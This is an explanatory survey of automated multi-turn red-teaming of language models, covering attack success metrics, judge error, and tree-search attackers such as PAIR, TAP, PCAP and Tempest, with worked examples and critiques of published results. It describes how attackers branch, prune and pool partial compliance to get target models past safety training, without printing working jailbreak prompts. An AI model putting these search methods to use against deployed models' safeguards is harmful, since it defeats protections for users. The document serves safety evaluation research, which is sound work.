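# Tree search and pruning in automated multi-turn red-teaming of language models

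## What does an automated multi-turn attacker search through?

Automated red-teaming is safety testing in which one language model looks for conversations that make another break its rules. The name comes from military exercises, where a "red team" plays the enemy. AI companies test their own models this way. For example, Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source testing toolbox it launched in October 2025, in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

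The *target* is the language model under test. The *attacker* is the language model that writes messages to the target. The *judge* is a model, or a simpler classifier, that scores the target's replies and decides whether a failure has occurred. Names vary a little. *Petri Concepts* (Meridian Labs) uses "auditor" for the attacker, and *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "victim" for the target.

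A test starts from a list of goals, each a short description of something the target should not do. For example, a museum's chatbot might host a daily riddle under instructions not to reveal the answer. The attacker's goal would be to get the chatbot to reveal it. The attacker could try in a single message or talk to the chatbot for a while first.

For some time, automated tests mostly sent a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people use whole conversations to attempt jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training. The models' defenses had reported single-digit failure rates under automated single-message attacks, but the human testers succeeded on more than 70% of the goals in HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the extra turns,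 because the attackers were also human rather than automated. The results did show that a good score against single messages is weak evidence of safety in conversation.

### What counts as a failure

In the riddle case a person could check every reply. Real goals are vaguer and there are thousands of replies, so testers rely on a judge, which makes mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the criterion a tester cares about (say, an expert's ruling on whether a reply violates a written policy) from the judge that approximates it. Suppose the target gives one reply per goal and fails on a share α of them. The judge flags a fraction TPR of the real failures and a fraction FPR of the harmless replies. The measured failure rate is then, on average, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In the paper's example, two targets both fail half the time,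 and the judge classifies 80% of each target's replies correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss failures on one target and to flag harmless replies on the other.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a cruder example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and sent them to three open-weight models. A judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a safety failure put the failure rate at 96.0%, while a language model with written scoring instructions put it at 2.7%. Of 50 final replies they reviewed from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English.

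The main metric in this field is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of goals for which the judge marks at least one reply as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts goals, not attacks. An attacker that succeeds on a goal after ninety-nine failures scores the same on that goal as one that succeeds immediately.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. If each independent attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but ninety attempts with the same attack succeed at least once about 60% of the time. *Best-of-N* means making N independent attempts and counting a success if any of them succeeds. Feng and colleagues write ASR@1 for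 one attempt per goal and ASR@N for N attempts, with a further mark for rates that count the target model's failure at any turn, not just in the final reply. Published figures can omit N. According to *SEMA* (2026), the rates reported for two multi-turn attackers, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, are effectively ASR@3 and ASR@10.

A tester also cannot infer ASR@10 from ASR@1. If one target has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal, and another always fails on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, both have an ASR@1 of 20%. With ten attempts per goal, the first target's rate rises to about 89%, while the second's stays at 20%.

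### Why a conversation can branch

The *conversation state* at a given turn is all the messages and replies up to that point. In *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for multi-turn attackers, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the target's reply at turn t as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where M is the target, q_t is the new message and H_{t−1} is the history of earlier messages and replies. In this formula, the reply depends on the past only through that history, so an attacker that has saved a copy can return to it and try a different message.

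Commercial interfaces mostly work this way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the developer interface to Claude as stateless, meaning the developer sends the full history with every request. A tester who dislikes the reply at turn six can resend the first five exchanges with a different sixth message, and the target receives no trace of the abandoned attempt. The tester can also write the target's earlier "replies" by hand, but a failure found that way is weaker evidence of what real users could run into, because the target might never have given those replies. Anthropic also has a beta feature, message threads, that stores the conversation so that later requests carry only the new messages, but a tester who wants to branch can leave it off.

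OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent and stateless. Developers can also continue from a stored response by giving its ID, and two requests with the same ID but different next messages fork the conversation. OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens again, so a fork at turn nine costs more than a fork at turn two, although each is one *target query*, meaning one message that the tester sends and the target answers.

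The edit button in consumer chat products serves the same purpose. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) edited rejected questions by hand and resubmitted them in ChatGPT and Gemini. When a product had no edit button, they started a new chat.

The target's randomness also adds branches to the search. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same message sent in the same state can produce a refusal once and an answer the next time. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, twenty times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label at least once among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". Even at temperature zero, where the model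 should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% changed between seeds. Larsen attributes these changes to rounding differences in the hardware and noise in the judge. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which presents a tree-based attacker, cites unpredictable replies as a reason for modelling dialogues as trees.

### How fast the tree grows

*Tempest* (2025) describes its tree-search attacker in the usual way, with each conversation state as a node and each turn as one level of the tree. The *depth* is the number of levels, and the *branching factor* is the number of alternative next messages the attacker tries from one node.

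With a branching factor of four, there are 4 possible one-turn conversations, 16 two-turn ones, 64 three-turn ones, and 4^10, or 1,048,576, ten-turn ones. A tester who reused shared openings could cover the whole ten-turn tree with 1,398,100 target queries, while playing every ten-turn conversation from the start would take more than ten million. If the tester also samples two replies to each message, to allow for the target's randomness, each node has eight children and there are more than one billion ten-turn conversations.

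Four options per turn is a simplification, since an attacker can write any text. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes the space of possible attack conversations as "exponentially large". Zhang and colleagues allow up to 50 interactions in the generous setting of their experiments and 10 in the strict one. Fifty queries would cover about one part in 28,000 of even the four-way, ten-turn tree.

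### Three ways to spend forty queries

After each reply, an attacker can continue, retry the turn, roll back to an earlier turn, start over, or stop. Zhang and colleagues call the policy that chooses among these moves "flow control". It determines how the attacker uses its budget of, say, 40 target queries.

The attacker could put all 40 into one long conversation. Each message can then build on the earlier ones, but a conversation that goes wrong is hard to recover. Feng and colleagues note that continuing after an early success may push the target back toward refusing.

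It could instead hold ten separate conversations of four turns each. Each would be an *independent restart*, an attempt that reuses nothing from earlier ones, so this is best-of-N with N equal to ten. This baseline is hard to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each at a high temperature, and reached an ASR of 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also with about fifty tries per goal. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Those were single messages, but the arithmetic of restarts is the same when each attempt is a conversation.

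The third option is a *pruned* tree, in which the attacker stops expanding weak nodes. The *beam width* is the largest number of nodes it keeps after each level. With a branching factor of four and a beam width of three, the first level takes 4 queries, and the attacker keeps the best three nodes. Each of the next three levels takes 12 queries, so four turns use 40 in total, compared with 340 for the full tree. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an early method of this kind, applies the idea to successive rewrites of a single message. Later methods apply it to whole conversations.

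The pruned tree produces twelve finished conversations and the restarts produce ten. However, the tree's twelve descend from at most three states at turn three, and possibly all from the same first message, while the restarts have ten separate openings. Tree search also requires a score for every unfinished conversation to choose which nodes to keep.

### The single-path baselines

Researchers usually compare tree methods with attackers that follow one conversation at a time. The standard ones are Crescendo and GOAT, which *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) still uses to represent the state of the art.

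Crescendo, from Russinovich and colleagues, opens with an innocuous question and escalates gradually, building on what the target has already written. Each run has up to ten rounds. When the target refuses, the attacker deletes the refused message from the target's history and tries another, up to ten times, so it branches a little but keeps only one conversation state at a time. By default it makes ten independent runs per goal. On GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded on average, and restarting raised the share of goals with at least one successful run to 98% (49 of 50).

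Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta built GOAT (*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, 2024), whose attacker reasons about each reply and chooses its next move from a list of seven known techniques. Each conversation stops at five turns, and the judge reads it only afterwards. With ten conversations per goal, GOAT had a success rate of 97% on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on GPT-4-Turbo, ahead of Crescendo under the same five-turn cap. The cap probably hurts Crescendo more because it needs longer to escalate. Crescendo's early scores do not carry over to GPT-5, a newer target, where it succeeded 18.3% of the time when Zhang and colleagues allowed ten interactions and required three judges to agree.

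### Failures that depend on the path

The museum chatbot declines to say whether the answer is a candle when a visitor opens by asking. Suppose the visitor instead chats about riddles first and gets the chatbot to agree to a game of hot-and-cold. Three turns later, the visitor asks the same question, word for word, and the chatbot replies that this guess is red hot. This is a *path-dependent failure*, which occurs only after particular earlier turns and not when the last message is sent alone.

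One refusal to the bare question does not prove that the earlier turns were necessary. If the chatbot would confirm the candle once in twenty times with no history, twenty bare attempts have a 64% chance of catching it, and the earlier turns were never needed. In practice, earlier turns tend to make compliance more likely rather than being strictly required. Russinovich and colleagues took a successful three-message conversation about profanity with Llama-2 70B and removed turns from it. The second message had a 36.2% chance of compliance when sent alone and 99.99% after the first. The third had a 17.3% chance with the first message missing and 99.9% with both in place. They estimated compliance from the word the reply was likely to begin with, on a single example, so the sizes of these effects deserve little weight, but their direction is clear.

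Restarts can also find path-dependent failures, since every restart is a whole conversation. The tree's advantage over them depends on how rare the right path is and whether the attacker can tell when it is on one. Suppose the riddle chatbot fails only after one exact sequence of four messages, with four options at each turn and no randomness in its replies. A restart that picks at random has a 1 in 256 chance of finding the sequence, so ten restarts have a 3.8% chance. The pruned tree from the 40-query example finds it every time if its scores always favour the right node. If the scores are uninformative, its chance is 12 in 256, or 4.7%, only slightly better than the restarts. If the attacker always drops the right opening because it looks unpromising, the tree never finds the failure, while the restarts still have a 3.8% chance.

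## How does Tree of Attacks with Pruning work?

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) adds branching to an earlier method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) designed PAIR to use few queries, and described it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. GCG, then the leading automated attack, needed access to the target's weights and about 256,000 queries per goal. PAIR only needs to send the target messages, and its successful attacks usually take no more than a few dozen queries.

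### One prompt, rewritten in a chain

PAIR runs in a loop. The attacker writes a prompt based on the goal, the target replies, and a judge checks whether the attack succeeded. If it didn't, the prompt, reply and verdict go into the attacker's history, and the attacker writes a short assessment of what to change, followed by a new prompt. The loop ends at the first success or after K steps. With the museum chatbot, the first prompt might request the riddle's answer outright, and after a refusal, the next might request a hint.

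A tester can run N of these chains in parallel, using at most N × K target queries. Chao and colleagues ran chains of up to twelve steps and found that success was most likely at the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond fifty steps, results got worse because the attacker got stuck in a loop. They recommend many short chains and default to 30 chains of three steps, or at most 90 queries. This is best-of-N with N = 30, except that the attacker can revise each attempt twice.

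A weakness of this setup is that many of PAIR's opening prompts use nearly identical strategies, as Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree of Attacks*. They suspect this happens because the attacker starts every chain from the same conversation history. They also found that most of the attacker's prompts were off-topic, meaning that they no longer asked for what the goal describes.

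It is unclear how much a tester gains from varying the chains. Chao and colleagues spread three instruction templates over their chains, and one template found 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna, an open-weight model, so the other two added at most six goals. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a larger gain. Its experiments ran single PAIR chains of three steps on two small models, and all the templates together covered 18 to 19 percentage points more than the best single template.

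### Branch, filter, query, keep the best

TAP has three settings: the branching factor b, the beam width w (Mehrotra and colleagues just say "width") and the maximum depth d. The search starts from a root that holds the goal and an empty history. It then repeats four steps:

1. For each surviving node, the attacker writes b new versions of the prompt. It can see the attempts that led to that node, with the target's replies and their scores.
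2. An evaluator model checks whether each new prompt still asks for the same thing as the goal, and TAP deletes those that don't. The target has not seen any of them yet, so a deleted prompt costs no target query.
3. TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target. The evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10, and a 10 counts as a success and ends the search.
4. If more than w nodes remain, TAP keeps the w with the highest scores, breaking ties arbitrarily, and deletes the rest.

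In the riddle example, with b = 4 and w = 10, the attacker writes four prompts, one of which asks how the museum chooses its riddles. That question is off-topic, so the filter removes it and the other three go to the chatbot. Suppose one gets a flat refusal and scores 1, one gets a vague hint and scores 4, and one gets a better hint and scores 6. There are fewer than ten nodes, so all three are kept, and the attacker writes four rewrites of each. When it rewrites the prompt that scored 6, it can see that prompt and its reply, but not those of the other two branches.

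Separate histories are meant to prevent the repetition. Thirty PAIR chains give the attacker the same starting history thirty times. TAP gives it the same starting history only four times, then continues from histories that differ. TAP becomes a single PAIR chain if b is 1 and both kinds of pruning are turned off.

The off-topic filter also helps keep later prompts on topic by removing off-topic attempts from the attacker's history. Mehrotra and colleagues observed that when an off-topic prompt stayed in the history, the next prompt was more likely to be off-topic too.

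### The tree holds prompts, not conversations

Each node in a TAP tree holds one version of a single prompt, along with the attacker's notes on how it reached that version. The target receives only the prompt, so each conversation with it contains one attacker message, even if the tree is ten levels deep. In PandaGuard's third-party version of TAP (*Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.tap*), for example, every query to the target is a new conversation containing one user message. PAIR queries the target in the same way.

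To reproduce a failure found with TAP, a tester can send the successful prompt by itself, because the levels above a node affect only what the attacker writes next. In a tree of conversation states, the tester would have to replay every exchange above the failure.

TAP therefore cannot find path-dependent failures. It would miss the riddle chatbot that fails only after a game of hot-and-cold, unless the attacker fits the whole game into one message. In return, TAP's findings are easy to reuse. Mehrotra and colleagues took 42 prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo and sent them to other models. GPT-4 failed on 24 of them, and Llama 2 7B on none.

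Azure's documentation for PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, lists TAP as a multi-turn attack, even though only the attacker has a conversation history in the original algorithm. PyRIT's defaults are width 3, depth 5 and branching factor 2. With those settings, the original algorithm would send the target at most 24 queries.

### The original results

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard list. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. TAP ran with branching factor 4, width 10 and depth 10. The query counts are averages per goal, including goals on which the attack failed.

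| Target | TAP: success | TAP: queries | PAIR: success | PAIR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

(The paper's introduction gives 37.7 queries for PAIR on GPT-4, but in its results table that number belongs to GPT-3.5.)

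These targets are now several generations old, so the absolute success rates are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with PAIR is more interesting, but it depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4 scored the replies during the search and also determined which attacks had succeeded, so any reply it wrongly judged successful ended the search and counted as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues put its false positive rate at 13%. When they labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP led PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo by 18 points, compared with 40 by GPT-4's scores.

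### From 340 possible queries to an average of 29

With these settings, the first level of the tree has 4 prompts. All of them fit within the width of 10, so the second level has 16. TAP keeps the best 10 of those, and each of the remaining eight levels has 40. If the filter never removes anything and no attack succeeds, the search sends the target 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser bound of w × b × d = 400. TAP averaged 28.8 queries on GPT-4.

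Part of the gap comes from stopping early. A success in the second level uses at most 20 queries, and on GPT-4 the attack succeeded for 45 of the 50 goals. But early stopping can't explain the whole gap, because if each of the five failed goals had used 340 queries, they alone would have pushed the average to 34.

The effect of pruning is clearer on Llama 2 because almost every search failed. The attack failed on 48 of 50 goals and averaged 66.4 queries per goal, so the failed searches averaged at most about 69 queries, a fifth of the maximum.

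The off-topic filter can save that much because a deleted prompt has no descendants, so the savings compound from level to level. If the filter removes half of the candidates at every level, the search sends 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries at the first four levels and 20 at each of the next six, for a total of 150. If it removes two-thirds, the total is about 63, which is close to the Llama 2 figure. Removing two-thirds also fits the observation that most of the attacker's prompts were off-topic.

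In PandaGuard's version of TAP, the filter also cuts the candidates down to the beam width before querying the target. With the paper's settings, this lowers the maximum number of queries from 340 to 94. The paper reports an average of 116.2 queries on Claude 3 Opus, so that experiment can't have used the same rule. The maximum number of queries can therefore differ more than threefold between implementations of TAP.

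The maximum number of queries also matters for the comparison with PAIR. PAIR had no successes on Llama 2 and averaged exactly 60.0 queries, which suggests that it had a limit of 60. On a hard goal, TAP could continue long after PAIR had to stop. TAP used fewer queries than PAIR on average on the GPT models, but the averages don't show how many of its successes came after the sixtieth query.

### Removing the branches or the filter

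Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts of TAP one at a time to see which ones matter, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The complete method succeeded on 84% of goals, with an average of 22.5 queries.

Without the off-topic filter, success fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries, about two and a half times as many ("nearly twice" in the paper's text). Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the lower success to off-topic prompts, which can take up the ten places in the beam. The chatbot will explain how the museum chooses its riddles, and if a helpful reply like that outscores a refusal, the search deletes the prompt meant to get the answer. The 12-point drop in success is six goals out of 50, so its size is uncertain.

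This experiment tested only the filter. Every run still pruned the tree to the ten best-scoring nodes, since it would otherwise grow exponentially. The results therefore don't show whether choosing nodes by score works better than choosing them at random.

Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%. A search with b = 1 follows one chain and sends at most ten queries, so a single run would have made an unfair comparison. According to a footnote, Mehrotra and colleagues ran this variant 40 times per goal and counted a success if any run succeeded. The variant used 33.1 queries on average, more than the complete method.

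The query count suggests that the independent restarts were very short, which weakens this result as evidence for branching. About 26 of the 50 goals failed, and even if those goals account for nearly all the queries, they averaged at most about 63 each, or about 1.6 for each of the 40 repetitions. This is probably because a chain without branches ends as soon as the filter deletes its only prompt, whereas a tree usually has sibling prompts to continue from. A fairer experiment would have let each chain replace a rejected prompt and continue.

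PAIR does not discard off-topic prompts, so its chains did not have this problem, yet it reached only 44% on the same target with 47.1 queries. Short chains are therefore less likely to explain the whole difference.

### TAP on newer models

TAP has kept its lead over PAIR on some more recent targets. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same attacker, Mixtral 8x7B, and counted only the first ten target queries for each of 100 goals. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, TAP succeeded on 62% of goals, compared with 22% for PAIR. The rates were 67% and 39% on GPT-4.1 mini, and 15% and 2% on Claude Haiku 5.5. Ten queries reach only the first few levels of a tree, so deep search can't explain TAP's lead here.

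The judge that determined these successes was independent of the evaluators that steered the searches, an improvement on the original comparison. Tan and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, a model that grades replies from 0 to 1. On Claude Haiku 5.5, TAP scored 0.207 and PAIR 0.222, so TAP's advantage on that model depends on the judge used. On the other two models, TAP did better on both measures.

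PAIR is a fairly weak baseline, however. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker during the attack and used TAP as one of the baselines. TAP did far worse than best-of-N when both had 120 attacker generations per goal.

### Persona-conditioned search

TAP's branches all start from the same instructions, and a single beam can fill up with variations on one idea. Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (PCAP), which runs several TAP searches in parallel, each in the voice of a different person.

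A language model first generates the personas (six in the main experiments), with details such as age, job and expertise. Another model rewrites the goal to suit each persona. For each persona, the attacker also gets short descriptions of two attack strategies from a list of twelve. Each persona has its own search, with branching factor 3, width 10 and depth 10, and all six searches stop as soon as one succeeds.

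PCAP's main change to the search is that prompts compete only with others from the same persona. In ordinary TAP, all prompts compete for the same ten places, so an approach that starts slowly can disappear after a level or two. PCAP reserves ten places for each persona, even if its early attempts score badly. By the same calculation as before, running six searches instead of one raises the maximum number of target queries from 249 to 1,494.

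Morasso and colleagues tested both methods on the same 50 AdvBench goals, with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B as the target and five different attackers. PCAP succeeded more often with every attacker. The success rate rose from 57.7% to 97.3% with Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, and from 41.0% to 98.0% with Granite 4.0 H Tiny, a much smaller model. PCAP also sent 1.6 to 4.5 times as many queries, so these figures alone don't show that six beams work better than one for the same number of queries.

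A side experiment comes closer to a fair comparison of PCAP and TAP. Morasso and colleagues gave PCAP another pruning rule, which discards candidates that are too similar in meaning (a cosine similarity above 0.75 between their text embeddings). With this rule and Granite 4.0 H Tiny as the attacker, PCAP succeeded on 96.1% of goals with 70.0 queries, while TAP succeeded on 41.0% with 69.5. With Llama 3.3 70B, PCAP succeeded on 94.6% with 61.8 queries, and TAP on 57.7% with 56.2. With Granite 3.3 8B, however, the rule lowered PCAP's success rate from 98.7% to 87.3%, slightly below TAP's 88.7%, and PCAP still sent more than twice as many queries as TAP.

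PCAP can clearly beat TAP at a similar cost, but the separate beams may contribute little to the improvement. When Morasso and colleagues added only the strategy descriptions to TAP, without personas, the success rate with Llama 3.3 70B rose by 34.7 points, compared with 39.6 for the complete method. Personas mainly increased the number of different successful prompts per goal, which is useful for collecting training data but does little for the success rate.

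The main PCAP runs left out a sentence from TAP's standard instructions that tells the attacker how the target's reply should begin. With the sentence restored, PCAP's success rate with Granite 3.3 8B was 81.2%, below TAP's, despite an average of 261.5 queries. The TAP baseline seems to have kept the sentence, so some of PCAP's advantage in the main runs may come from removing it.

The judging is also a little circular, since GPT-OSS 120B was the target, the off-topic filter and the evaluator. Its verdicts agreed with one human annotator's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

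PCAP uses personas, but each search still refines a single message to the target, as in TAP. Morasso and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work.

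## How does beam search over whole conversations work?

TAP branches between versions of a single message, while Tempest branches between whole conversations. *Siege* (Zhou, 2025) described the first version of Tempest, and the *Tempest* paper followed at the ACL conference later that year.

An AI system called Zochi did most of the research. Intology, the company that built Zochi, says in its announcement *zochi publishes a paper* that humans supplied only a general topic, "novel jailbreaking methods". Zochi chose to work on multi-turn attacks, designed and coded the method, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. People at Intology made the figures, checked the code and results, and answered the reviewers.

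### Scoring and pruning conversations

At each turn, the attacker writes B different next messages for every surviving conversation, and the target answers each one with that conversation's history in view. A judge then scores each reply from 0 to 10. A 0 is a refusal or a harmless reply, and a 10 is a complete failure. The scores in between measure *partial compliance*, where the target gives away part of what the goal describes. Tempest writes the score of reply m_t as γ(m_t) and adds up the scores along each conversation:

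Γ = γ(m_1) + γ(m_2) + … + γ(m_t)

Beam search keeps the K conversations with the highest Γ, drops the rest, and moves on to the next turn. In the paper's experiments, conversations stop after five turns.

Suppose B = 3 and K = 5, and the target is the museum's riddle chatbot. The attacker opens in three ways and then continues each conversation in three ways, so there are nine conversations after two turns. The scores might look like this:

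| Opening message | Score at turn 1 | Scores at turn 2 | Running sums (Γ) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer | 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | None |
| Asks for a hint | 3 | 0, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 7 | All three |
| Proposes a game of hot-and-cold | 1 | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 7 | The 4 and the 7 |

The latest reply in one of the surviving conversations was a refusal. The conversation stays because its first reply scored 3, which gives it a higher total than a conversation that started with a refusal and then scored 2. TAP ranks by the latest reply alone, so it would have reversed their order. All conversations competing at a given turn have the same length, so ranking them by sum is the same as ranking them by average score.

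The paper describes pruning in two ways. The pseudocode keeps the top K conversations, so all three openings in the example survive the first turn, even the one that scored 0. The text describes a stricter rule, which discards conversations that stay at zero or show only minimal compliance. That rule would probably have removed the direct request immediately, and perhaps the game too, even if the game only needed another turn to work.

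The paper also defines success in two ways. In one passage, an attack succeeds if any reply scores 10 or if Γ passes a preset threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give. Elsewhere, only a 10 counts. The difference could matter because a conversation that scores 3 on every turn ends with Γ = 15, even though no reply comes close to a complete failure. The pseudocode records a success only for a 10, so the published rates probably use that rule.

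### What the search costs

With B = 3 and K = 5, the first turn takes 3 target queries and the second takes 9. From the third turn on, Tempest continues five conversations in three ways each, which takes 15 queries per turn. A full five-turn search sends 3 + 9 + 3 × 15 = 57 queries. Without pruning, it would send 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363. Pruning saves no queries in the first two turns, and about three-quarters of the savings come in the last turn.

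Each target query also needs an attacker call to write the message and a judge call to score the reply, so 57 target queries require about 170 model calls.

Zochi tested Tempest on the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, another standard list of harmful requests. The attacker was Mixtral, an open-weight model with no special training for red-teaming, and the judge was based on GPT-4. The attack succeeded on 100% of goals against GPT-3.5-Turbo (with an average of 44.0 queries), 97% against GPT-4 (48.2 queries) and 92% against Llama 3.1 70B (51.8 queries).

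The paper doesn't give the values of B and K behind these results, but they were probably larger than in the example above. A search with B = 3 and K = 5 has sent only 42 queries by the end of turn four. An average of 44.0 would then mean that a typical success on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old and easily broken model, came on the very last turn. (The pseudocode says only that the search will "possibly stop" after a success, so another explanation is that it sometimes kept going.)

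### Sharing between branches

In plain beam search, branches affect each other only by competing for places. Tempest also shares information between them. It pools partial compliance from all branches, and the attacker sees this pool whenever it writes a message. If the chatbot reveals in one conversation that the answer gives off light, the attacker can use that clue in every other conversation, including ones where the chatbot has revealed nothing.

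According to the pseudocode, Tempest updates the pool after every reply, so later branches can use what earlier branches found in the same turn.

Tempest also extracts the sequence of tactics from branches that go well and prioritizes it in later messages. The attacker's instructions have one slot for partial successes on the current goal and another, not tied to the current goal, for strategies that have worked. The paper doesn't make clear whether the contents of the second slot carry over from one goal to the next. If they do, later goals are easier than earlier ones, and the 100 goals are not independent tests.

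The target never sees the pool, so a tester can reproduce a failure by replaying the messages from that one branch. It is harder to tell why the attack worked. The successful message might have worked because of the turns before it, or because of a clue from a branch that Tempest dropped two turns earlier. With that clue, the attacker might have succeeded in a fresh conversation.

An ablation that ran the same tree with sharing switched off could separate the two effects, but *Tempest* doesn't include one. The closest available comparison is with the first version, Siege, for which Zhou describes no sharing between branches. Siege had the same success rates as Tempest on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 (100% and 97%) and a higher one on Llama 3.1 70B (97%, against 92% for Tempest). Taken at face value, these results show no gain in success rate from sharing.

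However, that comparison is unreliable. The two papers describe different judges, one open-source and one based on GPT-4, yet they list identical results for Crescendo and GOAT, down to the decimal. Either Zochi did not rerun the baselines or one of the descriptions is wrong.

The average number of queries on GPT-4 also changed from 84.2 to 48.2, while the other two averages barely changed. Sharing might have reduced the number of queries the search needed, or one of the two GPT-4 figures might be a typo with the 8 and the 4 swapped.

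### What the branch-count experiment measures

The paper's main evidence for branching is an experiment on GPT-4 that varies the number of branches. Tempest succeeded on 41% of goals with one branch and 97% with five. With one branch, Tempest is an ordinary single-path attacker, and its success rate falls between the paper's figures for single attempts with Crescendo (31.7%) and GOAT (46.6%).

The experiment does not isolate the effect of branching, because five branches also use more queries. A single branch with one message per turn sends at most five queries. The five-branch version has the same 97% success rate as the version in the main results. If they are the same version, it averaged 48.2 queries, about ten times as many. Five separate chains would send at most 25, so in that case it must also have tried several continuations per branch.

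Repetition alone could in principle explain the whole gain. If every goal had the same 41% chance of success per attempt, seven independent attempts would succeed at least once 97.5% of the time, using at most 35 queries. Goals differ in difficulty, so this is the best case for restarts. Testing this explanation would require a third condition, with one branch restarted until it had used as many queries as the tree. The paper's comparisons of Tempest with ten restarts of Crescendo and of GOAT don't test it, because those are different attackers.

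### A replication on larger models

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran a modified version of Tempest's published code against ten newer models from eight developers. The smallest was Gemma 3 12B, and the largest were two versions of Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters each. Young tested every model on the same 100 JailbreakBench goals, in conversations of up to five turns.

| Target | Success rate | Target queries for all 100 goals |
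|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 115 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 306 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 715 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2,409 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1,269 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3,318 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 8,038 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 7,974 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 4,260 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 2,804 |

The highest success rates are the least informative about tree search because they mostly show that the attacker's opening messages were effective. The attack on Mistral Large 3 needed only 115 queries for 100 successes, so the first message usually worked and there was almost no tree to search. The attack on Gemma 3 12B needed about three queries per goal.

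The attack's success rate was 97% against Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Young concludes that reasoning offers real protection, but this is the study's only comparison between a model and its reasoning version. The attack also succeeded on 96% of goals against Cogito 2.1, which the study classes as a reasoning model. Earlier research is also mixed, and some attacks specifically exploit a model's visible reasoning.

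Kimi K2 Thinking also faced a shorter search than some of the other resistant models. The two GPT-OSS models each received nearly three times as many queries. The study's settings allow six new messages per branch and twelve active branches, so a full search would send 6 + 36 + 3 × 72 = 258 queries. The 58 failed searches against Kimi K2 Thinking can't have averaged more than 48 queries, and the study doesn't explain why they ended early. The target may have refused so consistently that pruning removed every branch. That would be a sign of robustness, but it would also mean that the search stopped with most of its allowed queries unused.

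The reported "average turns" to a successful attack are easy to misread. They go up to 22.7, even though no conversation could be longer than five turns. For nine of the ten models, the figure equals the number of stored attacker messages divided by 100 goals, including the goals on which the attack failed, so it does not measure how deep in a conversation the failures occurred. (GLM-4.6 is the exception, with a reported average of 2.0 and 242 stored messages.)

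The study used DeepSeek V3.1 to write the attacks, whereas *Tempest* used Mixtral, a much smaller model. (Young mistakenly gives the original attacker as GPT-4.) The new attacker also sorted refusals into eleven types and chose among seven strategies in response, which *Tempest*'s attacker did not do. The study's ten targets included none of the original three, so it can't show whether the original numbers are reproducible.

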